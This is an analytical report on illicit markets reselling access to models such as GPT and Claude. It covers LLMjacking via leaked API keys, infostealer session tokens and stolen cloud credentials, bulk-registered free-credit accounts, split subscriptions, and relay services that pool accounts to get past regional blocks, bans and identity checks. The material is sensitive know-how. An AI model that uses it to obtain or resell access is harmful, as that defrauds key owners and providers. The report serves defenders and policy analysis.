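# How illicit resale markets for AI model access work and which interventions shrink them

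## What is resold, who sells it and who buys it

Illicit resale of AI model access means selling the use of a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, without authorisation from its provider, the company that runs the model and charges for access to it. Buyers pay for a way to send requests to the model, which may be a password, a key, a share of another person's subscription, or a web address that passes requests along. They do not receive a copy of the model. Much of the business serves users in China, where the leading American providers do not offer their services, but resellers also attract customers elsewhere with large discounts.

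### How providers sell access

Most people use a model through a personal account on the provider's website or app. Some accounts are free. Others cost a flat monthly fee, such as $200 for an Anthropic Max plan, and let one person use the model up to a set limit.

Software developers usually buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model. The provider issues an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer's account, and bills that account for every token (a fragment of a word) the model reads or writes. A heavy user can get far more use from a flat-rate subscription than from spending the same amount on the API, which is one reason resellers want subscriptions.

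Cloud companies also sell access to AI models. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, and Amazon Web Services sells Anthropic's. Some large customers buy through a reseller, and OpenAI's business agreement covers customers who pay a reseller instead of OpenAI. Resale is therefore a normal part of the industry, but providers object to resale they have not approved.

### What providers forbid

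Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit Claude subscribers from sharing a login or API key, making their account available to anyone else, or reselling the service. They also prohibit access through automated software, except with an API key or where Anthropic explicitly permits it. OpenAI likewise tells users that an account is for the individual who created it.

Business customers have more freedom. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let them build Claude into products for their own customers, so a firm may charge lawyers for a research tool that runs on Claude. They may not resell the service itself "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement also lets customers offer applications to the public, but they may not resell or lease access to their accounts, or buy, sell or transfer API keys. OpenAI's *Service Credit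 Terms* also bar customers from selling, trading or giving away prepaid credit.

Providers also restrict where people may use their models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, people can have their accounts blocked or suspended for accessing or offering access to its services from an unsupported country, or for paying with a card from one. In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever that entity operates. Anthropic's reason, given in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), was that authorities in countries like China can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

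The main penalty for breaking these rules is losing the account, and Anthropic cannot impose fines. It may suspend a business customer it reasonably believes is reselling, and may ask for information to verify the customer's identity.

### Four kinds of resold access

Stolen credentials are the simplest case. A credential proves the right to use an account. It may be an API key, a password or a session token (the data that keeps a browser or program logged in). The seller hands over someone else's credential, and the owner pays for what the buyer uses. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) reports that one software architect found a $25,000 bill for use he had never authorised, and that an organisation's bill came to nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Kirk directs threat research at Okta, which sells login security,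 so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the cases are specific enough to be useful.

When resellers open accounts by fraud, the provider or a cloud company bears the loss instead of a customer. Resellers register accounts in bulk under invented identities to collect free trial credit, or fund them with stolen cards. Kirk describes a service that sold cheap access to Claude by hoarding the $100 credits that Amazon Web Services gives to new accounts. A configuration error by its operators exposed nearly 900 active users.

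In a split subscription, the seller pays for a genuine plan and divides its allowance among several strangers, each with an hourly quota. This involves no theft from a third party. Qian (2026), who has studied the Chinese side of the trade, lists it among the "relatively innocent" tactics, along with reselling other people's unused quota and exploiting corporate or educational discounts. The provider loses the difference between the price of the shared plan and what the members would have paid separately, if they would have paid at all.

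Unlike buyers of other kinds of resold access, a relay's customers never hold a credential for the provider. A relay is a service that accepts buyers' requests and forwards them to the provider through accounts it controls. Chinese developers call it a "transfer station", and some academic papers call it a "shadow API". The buyer points an ordinary program at the relay's address and pays the relay, often in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The relay spreads its customers' requests across a set of accounts and keys called an account pool. The pool can combine stolen keys, fraudulent accounts and subscriptions, so a relay can be built from the other kinds of resold access.

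Few sellers do all of this themselves. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), a vendor's survey based largely on a Chinese forum, describes a supply chain in which merchants sell virtual payment cards and bulk-registered accounts to the operators of account pools, who in turn supply the relays. Qian also describes sellers of foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks, and small traders who buy relay access wholesale and offer it on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Lenhard notes that many operators run both the pool and the relay, so these are roles more than separate firms.

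The sellers range from anonymous individuals to small offices. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA security research centre in Germany, examined the public details of 17 relays and found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them. Only one had a valid corporate registration. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models.

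### Lawful aggregators and the blurred line

Some intermediaries are legitimate. OpenRouter, the best known, lets developers reach many providers' models through one account, and Qian describes such aggregators as charging standard rates under transparent agreements with the providers. A relay can look identical to the customer, since both offer one address, one bill and a long menu of models. Zhang and colleagues set out criteria for telling documented channels from shadow APIs:

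| Criterion | Documented channel | Shadow API |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the provider | Publicly documented | Undocumented |
| Key used with the provider | The user's own | The intermediary's |
| Legal entity | Verifiable company | Typically an individual |
| Registration number | On a business or website register | Rarely disclosed |
| Legal documents | Terms, service agreement, privacy policy | Often absent |
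| Regions | Authorised regions only | Gets around regional blocks |
| Payment | Corporate invoices | Personal WeChat or Alipay accounts, or dollars |

A service can fall on one side without matching every row. Under the study's narrower working test, a shadow API reaches proprietary models indirectly, serves restricted regions, sells access on its own credentials or credits, and does not document its upstream route. The last condition matters most. OpenRouter also sells its own credits, so the row about keys would count against it, but Zhang and colleagues exclude it because it discloses where it sends requests. The regional condition makes the definition too narrow to cover the whole trade, since it would exclude a reseller that ran entirely on stolen keys but served only customers in supported countries.

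Price does not show whether a provider has approved a relay. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold recent OpenAI and Anthropic models to individuals paying by card or PayPal, and half of them charged the official price or more. Wu and colleagues did not try to establish which relays had the providers' approval, and say that they accuse no operator of malicious conduct. Customers would have had little evidence either way. Kirk similarly notes that people who buy from discounted services with professional-looking websites may not realise they are breaking a provider's terms.

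A relay's software does not show whether the relay is illicit. According to Lenhard, almost every relay he has examined runs on one of two open-source gateway programs, which ordinary companies also use to manage their own accounts and budgets. In his view, the operation becomes illicit when the operator loads the program with stolen, leaked or pooled keys and resells the access against the providers' terms.

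"Illicit" therefore covers more than "illegal". Using a stolen API key or payment card is a crime almost everywhere. Opening accounts under invented names to collect free credit may be fraud, depending on the country. Selling four strangers a share of one's own paid plan is usually only a breach of contract.

Writers on the subject disagree most about sales into China. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, say that the resellers are acting illegally and that Washington already has the tools to pursue them. Qian calls the same business a grey economy. Both descriptions can be right, because a sale in an unsupported region breaks Anthropic's commercial terms, and a sale to a person or country under American sanctions could also break the law. Relays can also violate Chinese rules, which require an official filing and a security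 assessment for a public AI service. Qian finds that small operators mostly skip the filing without punishment, and that the risk grows with the size of the business.

### Who buys, and why

Lenhard says people mainly use resold access to get cheap tokens, get around regional blocks, and collect outputs to train other models. The first two often go together. A developer in Shanghai who wants to use Claude directly needs a foreign phone number, an overseas card with a matching billing address, and a connection that hides their location. A relay removes these obstacles and usually charges less than Anthropic would. Qian found that buyers include professors, students, technology workers, hobbyists, and companies that route internal work through relays or build them into their own products.

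Academic research gives the firmest measure of ordinary demand. Zhang and colleagues looked at papers with public code from two major 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched other public code for the relays' addresses and found 187 papers, 116 of them published at peer-reviewed venues. Most of the authors worked at institutions in regions such as China where providers restrict access. The method finds only people who publish their code, so it cannot show how common relays are among companies or private users. It does show that many buyers use relays openly, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a relay as misconduct in itself.

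Buyers who want training data are harder to count. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and providers forbid customers to do it for competing models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts for this purpose, and a White House memo in April described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" behind Chinese distillation campaigns. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House both misread the evidence, and that the accounts belong to a much larger commercial market that serves everyone, including the laboratories. The disagreement matters for policy because closing one laboratory's accounts is a different task from shrinking a market with thousands of other buyers. Lenhard's anonymous forum sources say that distillation is a business worth billions of yuan, but they offer no figures that can be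 checked.

Buyers may also want privacy or a way around a ban. Both motives are inferred from how the trade works, and there is no comparable evidence of how common they are. A person who does not want to give a provider a name, card or identity document can pay a relay instead, although the relay's operator can then read every request. Providers enforce their rules mainly by closing accounts, so anyone who has lost an account can regain use of the model by buying access through someone else's.

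### From key resellers to relay services

Resellers of keys and accounts appeared soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (2026), an unsigned blog essay. The essay cites few sources and wrongly says the CISPA team tested the models behind all 17 relays, when the team tested three, so it is safest to treat it as a rough outline. OpenAI's rules are firmer evidence of the early trade. By 14 March 2023, OpenAI (2023) had barred customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys without its consent, and from using its services outside supported countries. A user quoted these clauses in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Folks selling membership in API key teams for $150*.

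According to the essay, OpenAI's block on API access from mainland China on 9 July 2024 increased demand for intermediaries. When Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming assistant, in 2025, a flat-rate subscription became a cheap way to get heavy use, and splitting or reselling subscriptions became a business. Anthropic announced its ownership rule that September and, according to the essay, began checking in January 2026 that requests made on a subscription came from its own software.

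In April 2026 Anthropic started checking the identity of selected users by asking for a government document and a live selfie. By then the relays were an organised market. In June Lenhard was tracking the prices of 49 of them, and found comparison sites and affiliate programmes serving the trade. Individual services remained short-lived, with 4 of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified gone by the time they finished writing. In October IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relayed a report that brokers' sales of Claude access to Chinese users had expanded rapidly, thirteen months after Anthropic tightened its rules on Chinese-owned companies.

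## Where the resold access comes from

A reseller who undercuts the official price needs a cheaper source of access. That source determines who is billed and how long the reselling can continue before that person or company notices. Few reports include when the victim noticed, so the last column of this table is based partly on how providers bill each kind of account.

| Route | What the seller gets | Who pays | When they are likely to notice |
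|---|---|---|---|
| Keys leaked in code or apps | An API key that works until someone revokes it | The developer who owns the key | At a spending alert or the next bill |
| Session tokens taken by malware | A logged-in account, often a subscription | The account holder | When the allowance runs out early, if at all |
| Stolen cloud credentials | Use of AI models through a company's cloud account | The company | After hours or days, at an alert or the bill |
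| Exposed model servers | Use of the server's own model, or of keys stored on it | Whoever runs the server | Late, through slow service or higher costs |
| Unprotected chatbots | Answers from the model behind the chatbot | The business that runs it | Late, because customers' requests hide the extra ones |
| Free credit | Many small allowances | The provider or cloud company | When it links the accounts to one another |
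| Stolen cards | A funded account in an invented name | The cardholder, then usually the provider | When the cardholder disputes the charge |

Most of the measurements below come from Google, Okta, Wiz, Palo Alto Networks, Pillar Security, Entro Security and JetStream Security, which all sell security products or services that alarming cases help them sell. University researchers did the studies of iPhone apps and free allowances.

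### Keys leaked in code and apps

Programmers sometimes expose API keys, commonly by publishing code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, with a key still inside. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately leaked working Amazon Web Services keys on GitHub, Reddit and Pastebin, a site for posting text. Automated programs tested the keys, checked what they allowed, and tried to run AI models with them. Thieves clearly watch these sites, but the experiment could not establish whether they meant to resell the access.

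Apps can leak keys too. If a developer builds a key into an app, anyone who inspects the traffic from their own phone may be able to copy it. *Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its sample was 444 free apps with AI features from the US App Store, according to Cybersecurity News' *AI-Powered iOS Apps Leaking LLM API Credentials Through Network Traffic* (2026). The researchers captured the traffic between each app, its developer's server and the AI provider, and checked whether a stranger could use the credentials in it.

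CyberInsider's *Hundreds of iPhone apps found leaking OpenAI Gemini credentials* reports that 282 of the 444 apps (64%) exposed a credential or a way into the developer's server. The researchers classed 146 of those as fully exploitable, meaning an outsider could send any request and the developer would pay. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* reports their finding that 26% of the apps leaked an API key. Gao and colleagues did not measure how many of the apps thieves had already found, and developers of paid apps may be more careful than developers of free ones.

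A stolen key can lead to charges far above the developer's normal spending. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* reports a Reddit user's allegation that a stolen Google Cloud key led to $82,314 in charges over two days, compared with the usual $180 a month. Google says it now detects and blocks leaked keys when someone tries to use them with Gemini, its AI model.

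In October 2026, thieves targeted companies that store many customers' keys. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine services for building or running AI software that disclosed break-ins that month, with three more added by 3 November. One of the nine, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach. The intruders looked for stored settings, especially those that gave access to AI models.

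Read and McCarthy, of the cloud security vendor Wiz, traced two business keys stolen in one of these breaches. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested keys belonging to several organisations in a one-minute sweep. The two stolen keys then carried only 14 to 120 calls a day. After four days, the thief began using one of them heavily, making about 800,000 calls in 30 hours before the key stopped working. About 90% of the calls succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models. The owner therefore had several days to spot the theft while it cost almost nothing.

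Read and McCarthy think relays encourage these thefts by giving thieves an easy way to sell what they take. Two of the companies instead blamed attempts at distillation. Both explanations could be true, since a laboratory that wants another model's outputs can buy them from a relay.

### Session tokens taken by malware

An infostealer is a malicious program that copies passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer and sends them to a thief. People often install one by accident, for example with a pirated or altered video game. Session tokens are valuable because, as Kirk explains, a thief who reuses one can skip the password and any second login step, which the website has already checked.

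Kirk's team at Okta analysed 7 gigabytes of data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and posted on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026. The team found thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, but only dozens of working API keys in plain text. One would expect many more tokens than keys if most of the victims were not programmers.

The sample is weaker evidence about AI accounts than the totals suggest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for many services, so a stolen Google token does not show that its owner paid for Gemini. The team also examined only one collection, and thieves may have held back their most valuable credentials to sell privately. Kirk did find sellers openly advertising stolen tokens, along with software that checks whether the tokens still work.

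Other thieves target developers directly. JetStream Security's *LLM Keys Are Being Targeted* (2026) describes an attack in which an employee asked Google's AI how to update Claude's command-line tools and ended up with malware that took AI keys. On 7 May 2026, only 3 of 93 antivirus vendors flagged the malicious file. Thieves have also planted malware in packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Each infected package steals credentials from a developer's machine and then spreads into other code the developer publishes. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, thinks these attacks could supply relays for years. That seems too pessimistic, because a stolen key becomes useless once its owner replaces it.

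Owners probably take longest to notice when a thief is using their flat-rate subscription, because the monthly charge stays the same and the only sign may be an allowance that runs out sooner than usual.

### Stolen cloud credentials

Large thefts usually involve cloud accounts. A company may rent storage, databases and computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft under one account, which can often run AI models too. A thief with broad enough permissions can switch those models on even if the company has never used them.

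Sysdig, a cloud security company, first identified LLMjacking in May 2024. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, Sysdig later saw costs approach $100,000 a day on victims' accounts running Claude 3 Opus, an expensive model at the time. Wiz's *LLMjacking for roleplaying campaign*, a threat database entry, summarises an August 2024 case in which researchers observed about 75,000 successful calls in 48 hours on hijacked access. Most of that use appeared to serve a website for role-play with AI characters. The single key that Wiz followed in October 2026 carried nearly ten times as many successful calls in 30 hours.

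The broadest recent account is Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated that year. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that the victims were finance, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Several had never activated the AI services that the thieves used, so they had no reason to check their bills for those charges.

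Google reported that one attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and that one relay, which sold unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, left a victim with almost $1 million in charges. Those charges probably built up over a longer period than the eight hours, although Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, presents the two figures as one episode. Sugue reports them separately. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google as saying that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million in total at some organisations. Google is unlikely to have chosen $100,000 as its daily figure if one victim had lost almost ten times that in eight hours.

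Unit 42 describes attackers who added exposed credentials to a relay within minutes and ran up a bill of nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Kirk mentions a bill of the same size in very similar words, and neither names the victim, so both may be describing the same case.

The smaller cases show how a thief can extend a first break-in. A group that Google calls UNC6993 got in through a key that the victim had configured badly. The key was for a service account, a login that software uses instead of a person. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, the group tried to create more keys and switch on more services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. A different attacker signed victims up for pay-as-you-go use of expensive models and watched their billing pages to see how much they owed.

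Unit 42 gives two reasons why companies are slow to notice the theft. Many providers set no usage limit by default and add up the charges at the end of a billing period. A thief who takes over an administrator's account can also remove any spending limit and turn off the alerts. Unit 42 says victims then have little chance of recovering the money.

The thief and the reseller are often different people. Google found some groups that specialise in breaking in and others that run "LLM Mixers", its term for relays that pool stolen keys. In one investigation, it saw two such groups working together. Breaking in has also become faster. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google traced one campaign in which a suspected criminal broke into a company's cloud account and used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under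 six hours.

### Exposed servers and open chatbots

A thief may not need a credential. Some organisations run open models, which anyone may download and run, on hardware they own or rent. If they forget to require a password, anyone who finds the server on the internet can use the model. The organisation pays for the electricity or the rented hardware, and may see no separate charge for the extra requests.

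Cohen and Fogel (2026) studied this route for Pillar Security in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, using a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a badly protected system. They recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. Some came from an operation that found open servers, tested them, and sold access through its own marketplace. The operation typically tested a server two to eight hours after public scanning services had examined it. The marketplace offered models from more than 30 providers and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

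The total of 35,000 sessions overstates what the resellers did. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to files and databases, and Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that campaign and the marketplace. They also report an average of 972 attacks a day, but 35,000 sessions over 40 days is 875 a day. More importantly, a honeypot records only attempts, so its data can't be used to estimate how much of the marketplace's supply came from hijacked servers. A server running an open model also could not have provided GPT or Claude.

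An exposed gateway is more useful to a reseller. A gateway is a program that passes a company's requests to several AI providers and stores the company's keys for each of them. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 internet-facing copies of LiteLLM, the most popular open-source gateway, and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Anyone who found one of these could have sent requests to its owner's paid models.

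Customer-service chatbots are another source of access, because many run on a commercial model and answer anyone who visits the website. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that used the chatbot of Chipotle, an American restaurant chain, to answer requests from programming tools. Chipotle would have paid for those answers. Cohen and Fogel also list support and sales chatbots without logins or usage limits among the systems that attackers were exploiting.

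### Free credit, trials and stolen cards

Resellers who open accounts in bulk can also seek credit meant for start-ups, which can be far larger than ordinary trial credit. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000. Kirk describes a service that claimed to run on such credit. One AI video company received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month.

Hou and colleagues, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, made the most systematic study of free access. They searched GitHub for open-source software that turns the free use meant for a website or app into an API that other programs can call. Their 24 queries returned 5,181 distinct projects, which they narrowed down by examining the code, partly with an AI model. Two researchers had already labelled a smaller set by hand. The final 513 projects drew on 64 AI services by 1,588 separate routes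 through the code.

The researchers checked every project the search selected and confirmed 507 of 510. They also checked 100 rejected projects and found two that belonged in the collection. The count is therefore reliable for the kind of software they searched for, although it misses private code and projects that use unusual terms.

Most of this software is new, with 477 of the 513 projects created in 2026 and half of all projects appearing between August and October. More than half of the 513 used the free web version of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. On 304 of the 1,588 routes, the software could choose or switch between accounts, so an operator could use the allowances of many accounts. The researchers obtained the terms of 62 services, and 58 of them explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices examined, such as automated access or account sharing.

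A project can exist without anyone using it to sell access. A hobbyist can run the same software at home, and half of the projects had no more than one star, GitHub's measure of popularity. Some evidence does point to resale. In April 2026, the maintainer of one popular project complained that operators were registering DeepSeek accounts in bulk and using the software to serve other people. Hou and colleagues also cite an incident at Kilo Code, a programming service, where attackers created thousands of accounts to claim free credit, then sold the accounts or charged others to use them.

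Nobody receives an unexpected bill when resellers abuse free credit, so the abuse may continue until the provider or cloud company links their accounts through a shared address, device or payment card.

Stolen payment cards are the least documented route. Kirk mentions fraudulent sign-ups, as do Hou and colleagues, but neither source counts accounts that sellers funded with stolen cards. When a cardholder reports the charge, the bank can reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The provider has already delivered the service by then, so it usually loses the money and may also owe the bank a fee. The report can come weeks after the charge, since many people check their card statements only once a month. A provider that bills after use may find out sooner, when the card fails.

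### How much of the supply is stolen

Qian considers it hard to verify how much resold access is stolen. No study described here breaks down the supply by source, and each research method tends to find one kind. Mandiant and Unit 42 hear from companies with large, unexplained bills, so they see theft. They don't hear about four strangers sharing a paid plan, because that leaves no victim to call an investigator. Hou and colleagues excluded software that relies only on paid subscriptions or developer APIs, so their sample of 513 projects cannot be used to compare free access with other sources.

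Low prices alone do not show that a relay's access is stolen. Unit 42 argues that relays cannot profit by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount, and that many operators therefore turn to stolen credentials. The first claim is sound, but the second does not follow from it, because operators can also get cheap access from free credit, educational discounts or flat-rate subscriptions.

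Better evidence comes from tracing keys to the relays that use them. Unit 42 connected malicious requests in some of its cases to servers running relay software, and one of those servers hosted a public price list. David (2026) notes in *LLMjacking* that Google believes the $60-a-month service runs on stolen keys. These cases show that stolen keys reach relays with paying customers, but not how often, because investigators started from the theft and worked forwards to the relay. A fair estimate would require tracing the supply of a random sample of relays back to its source.

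There is also good evidence for the other kinds of supply. Lenhard's survey found merchants who sell bulk-registered accounts to pool operators. These merchants would have little business if stolen keys met most of the demand. Kirk found both fake sign-ups and account theft, but did not say which was larger.

The largest source of resold access also depends on whether one counts accounts or use. Access stolen from a single company can produce a bill of nearly $1 million, while an account with $100 of free credit can supply only $100 of use at face value. It would take about 10,000 of those accounts to match the one theft, so stolen credentials could be a small share of the accounts in the market but a large share of the use.

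A big relay would have difficulty running on stolen keys alone. Unit 42 says that relays can generate tens of millions of calls a day. The stolen key that Wiz followed carried calls at a rate of about 640,000 a day, so a relay handling ten million would need about 16 such keys at once and would have to replace each one that its owner shut off. An operator who also uses farmed accounts and subscriptions can keep serving customers when one source is cut off, so the stolen share probably varies between relays and from week to week.

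## How a relay turns many accounts into one service

Stolen keys, farmed accounts and split subscriptions have different limits and stop working at different times. A relay uses free software to hide these differences from its customers, who deal with one address, one key and one bill.

### One request from buyer to model and back

A relay gives each customer a key of its own. The key works only at the relay's address, so OpenAI or Anthropic cannot revoke it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe how such an intermediary handles a request, whether or not the provider has approved it. With the provider's part added, the steps are:

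1. The relay checks the customer's key.
2. It chooses an account from its pool that can run the requested model.
3. It attaches that account's credential and forwards the request.
4. The provider checks the credential, runs the model and counts the tokens against the account.
5. The relay passes the reply back as it arrives, records the tokens used and charges the customer.

The provider and the relay keep separate records of the same request. The provider bills the account used to send it, which may be the relay operator's own, stolen, or registered under a false identity. The relay bills the customer at its own rate, by token or by prompt.

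Encryption protects the connection on each side of the relay, but the relay itself handles the request as readable text. The operator can read it or send it to a cheaper model than the customer paid for. The provider sees the relay's account and internet address, not the customer's.

Relays also translate requests between formats, because each provider expects its own. Hou and colleagues began their study of free-access software with 76 projects, of which 71 accepted requests in OpenAI's format and 34 in Anthropic's, so at least 29 accepted both. A customer can therefore keep using a program written for one provider while the relay sends its requests to another.

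A request may also pass through several intermediaries. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* cites the example of a developer who buys from a Taobao reseller. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends its requests through OpenRouter. Each business repeats the steps above, and the model's provider deals only with the last one.

### Why one pool can serve hundreds of buyers

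Most customers use a model for only a small part of the day. Suppose 300 people each have a request running 5% of the time, independently of one another. On average 15 requests would be running at once, and rarely more than 25. If each account could handle one request at a time, 30 accounts would be enough for all 300 people.

Demand on a relay is uneven because developers in the same country tend to work the same hours, and a programming assistant can keep an account busy for a long time. Spreading requests across accounts does not add credit, so the pool must still hold enough for everything its customers use.

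The relay software decides which account carries each request. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined five open-source gateways that they could run themselves. By default, all five chose accounts by model, provider or similar settings, not by customer, and spread requests across every account that could handle them. Three of the five chose again for every request, so one customer's conversation could pass through many accounts, and one account could carry requests from many customers.

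Operators can also limit the use of each account, check for failing accounts, and keep a customer on the same account for a while, according to Xie and colleagues. One project that Hou and colleagues studied used a simpler rule, taking the first working account with allowance left and moving to the next when the allowance ran out.

### What happens when a provider shuts an account

When an account stops working, the relay can send the request through another one. The customer's key and address stay the same, so the customer may notice only a delay. In a pool of 50 equal accounts, losing one removes 2% of the capacity, whereas someone who had bought a single stolen password would lose all access.

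The operator still has to replace the account. The unsigned essay *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* says a shared subscription account typically lasts one to three months and a new account costs $7 to $20, but gives no source for either figure.

Frequent switching between accounts also raises the cost of each request. Providers store the processed form of long text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as the instructions at the start of every request from a programming assistant. Reusing this stored text, called a prompt cache, can cost 90% less than processing it again. The cache normally belongs to one customer organisation. Qian points out that a relay that keeps changing accounts therefore loses the discount, and its customers pay full price for the repeated text.

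A provider disrupts a relay more by shutting many accounts at once than by shutting them one at a time. The remaining accounts must carry all the traffic, so they reach their limits sooner. Customers in the middle of long tasks may lose access until the operator finds more accounts.

### Why the same software has lawful uses

Most relays use one-api or its fork, new-api, which is a copy that other developers have taken over and changed. Willison (2026), a software developer, calls both legitimate products for spreading requests across a set of credentials.

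A company might have contracts with three AI providers and want 200 employees to use them. A gateway lets it give each employee a key, set a budget for each key and switch providers during an outage. The employees never see the company's own credentials, which makes a leak less likely. All of these functions are also useful to a relay selling access to strangers.

According to SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy*, 11 of the 17 relays that Zhang and colleagues identified ran on one-api or new-api. SOCRadar, a security vendor, also repeats the mistaken claim that the team tested the models behind all 17, so its count deserves some caution. But the count is consistent with Lenhard's finding that almost every relay he examined used one of two open-source gateways.

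This shared software is a poor target for enforcement. Removing it from GitHub would inconvenience lawful users, while relays could keep running their existing copies. Copying is already common in this field. Hou and colleagues found 1,828 saved code changes that appeared in more than one project, spread across 90 of the 513 projects they studied.

### Who supplies the relay

The software needs a steady supply of working accounts, which come from a chain of specialists. According to Qian, most of these specialists never deal directly with one another. The last column of this table is inferred from that structure.

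| Link | What it provides | What the others can do if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Account merchants | Accounts registered in bulk or acquired from others | Relays buy elsewhere or register their own |
| Phone-number suppliers | Foreign numbers for sign-up checks | Merchants use another supplier |
| Card and network suppliers | Overseas payment cards and internet connections | Merchants and relays use another supplier |
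| Relay operators | The address, software, payment system and daily upkeep | Merchants sell to another relay, and customers move to it |
| Secondary resellers | Small packages of access for individuals | Customers buy from another reseller or from a relay |

Other specialists study Anthropic's software for changes to its checks, and some agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. SOCRadar also lists separate suppliers of phone numbers, face videos and identity scans. SOCRadar's account is so similar to Qian's that it may not be independent evidence.

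Qian argues that this division of labour makes the trade hard to shut down. If a provider suspends a relay's operator, the account merchants still have stock and the customers still want access, so someone can set up a replacement within hours. Qian also estimates that a relay costs about $140 to set up, which supports the argument, but gives no source for either figure. The claim about hours is an informed judgment, and the profiles of the participants come from informal conversations.

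The argument also depends on each link having several interchangeable suppliers. It is weaker for the many operators who, as Lenhard noted, run both the account pool and the relay. If a provider closes all of such an operator's accounts, it shuts down the relay as well as the account pool, and customers have to find another relay with spare capacity.

### Poison Claude and Ecomagent

Okta investigated two services in mid-2026 that claimed to rely on different kinds of free credit.

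Poison Claude hoarded the $100 credits that Amazon offered new customers. Amazon offered another $100 to customers who completed certain tasks. Poison Claude sold access to four Claude models for cryptocurrency, and openly explained on its website that it sent each request to one of the accounts it had collected. Okta thought those accounts were probably registered fraudulently.

Customers could buy a package of tokens or pay a flat monthly fee for a set number of prompts. The flat plans did not limit prompt length, so for the same fee, a customer who sent whole documents could use far more credit than one who asked short questions.

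The relay's operators left its status page open by mistake, and it listed 881 registered users, 872 of them active. A 99% activity rate would be remarkable for any subscription service, and "active" may only mean that the operators had not disabled the account. The figures are therefore better evidence of how many people had signed up than of how many were using the service.

Such a pool would need roughly hundreds of new accounts a month. If each of the 872 users consumed $50 of Claude a month at the provider's official prices, the relay would need $43,600 of credit each month, or 436 accounts with $100 each. Losing one account would hardly matter, but losing the merchant who supplies the accounts, or the free-credit offer, could close the service.

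Okta reported Poison Claude to Anthropic and to Cloudflare, whose network had hidden the website's location. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the site. By 16 July, Cloudflare had declined to act against a second domain, which Okta had connected to the address that received customers' requests. The warning would not stop programs already sending requests to that address, so existing customers could probably keep using the service.

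Ecomagent offered unlimited use of Claude and OpenAI models and said its low prices came from start-up credits. Its documentation included a sample reply with an identifier typical of Claude running on Google's cloud, but when Okta tested the service, none of the replies had it. The operators may have changed suppliers, removed the identifier or given a false account of their source. Okta could not tell which from the replies, and an ordinary customer would have no better chance. An exposed status page showed fewer than 1,000 users.

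Start-up credit would make a relay easier to supply, because Google's largest award, $350,000, equals 3,500 of Amazon's $100 credits. It would also make the relay more fragile, because Google could remove most of the relay's supply by cancelling one award.

### How concentrated is the supply?

A large number of relays does not mean there are many independent suppliers. The essay mentions an unaudited estimate of more than 150,000 relays in mainland China by the end of 2024, but many of them could be drawing on the same accounts. If 100 relays each had their own pool of accounts, closing one pool would disrupt one relay, but if they were split evenly among five shared pools, it would disrupt 20.

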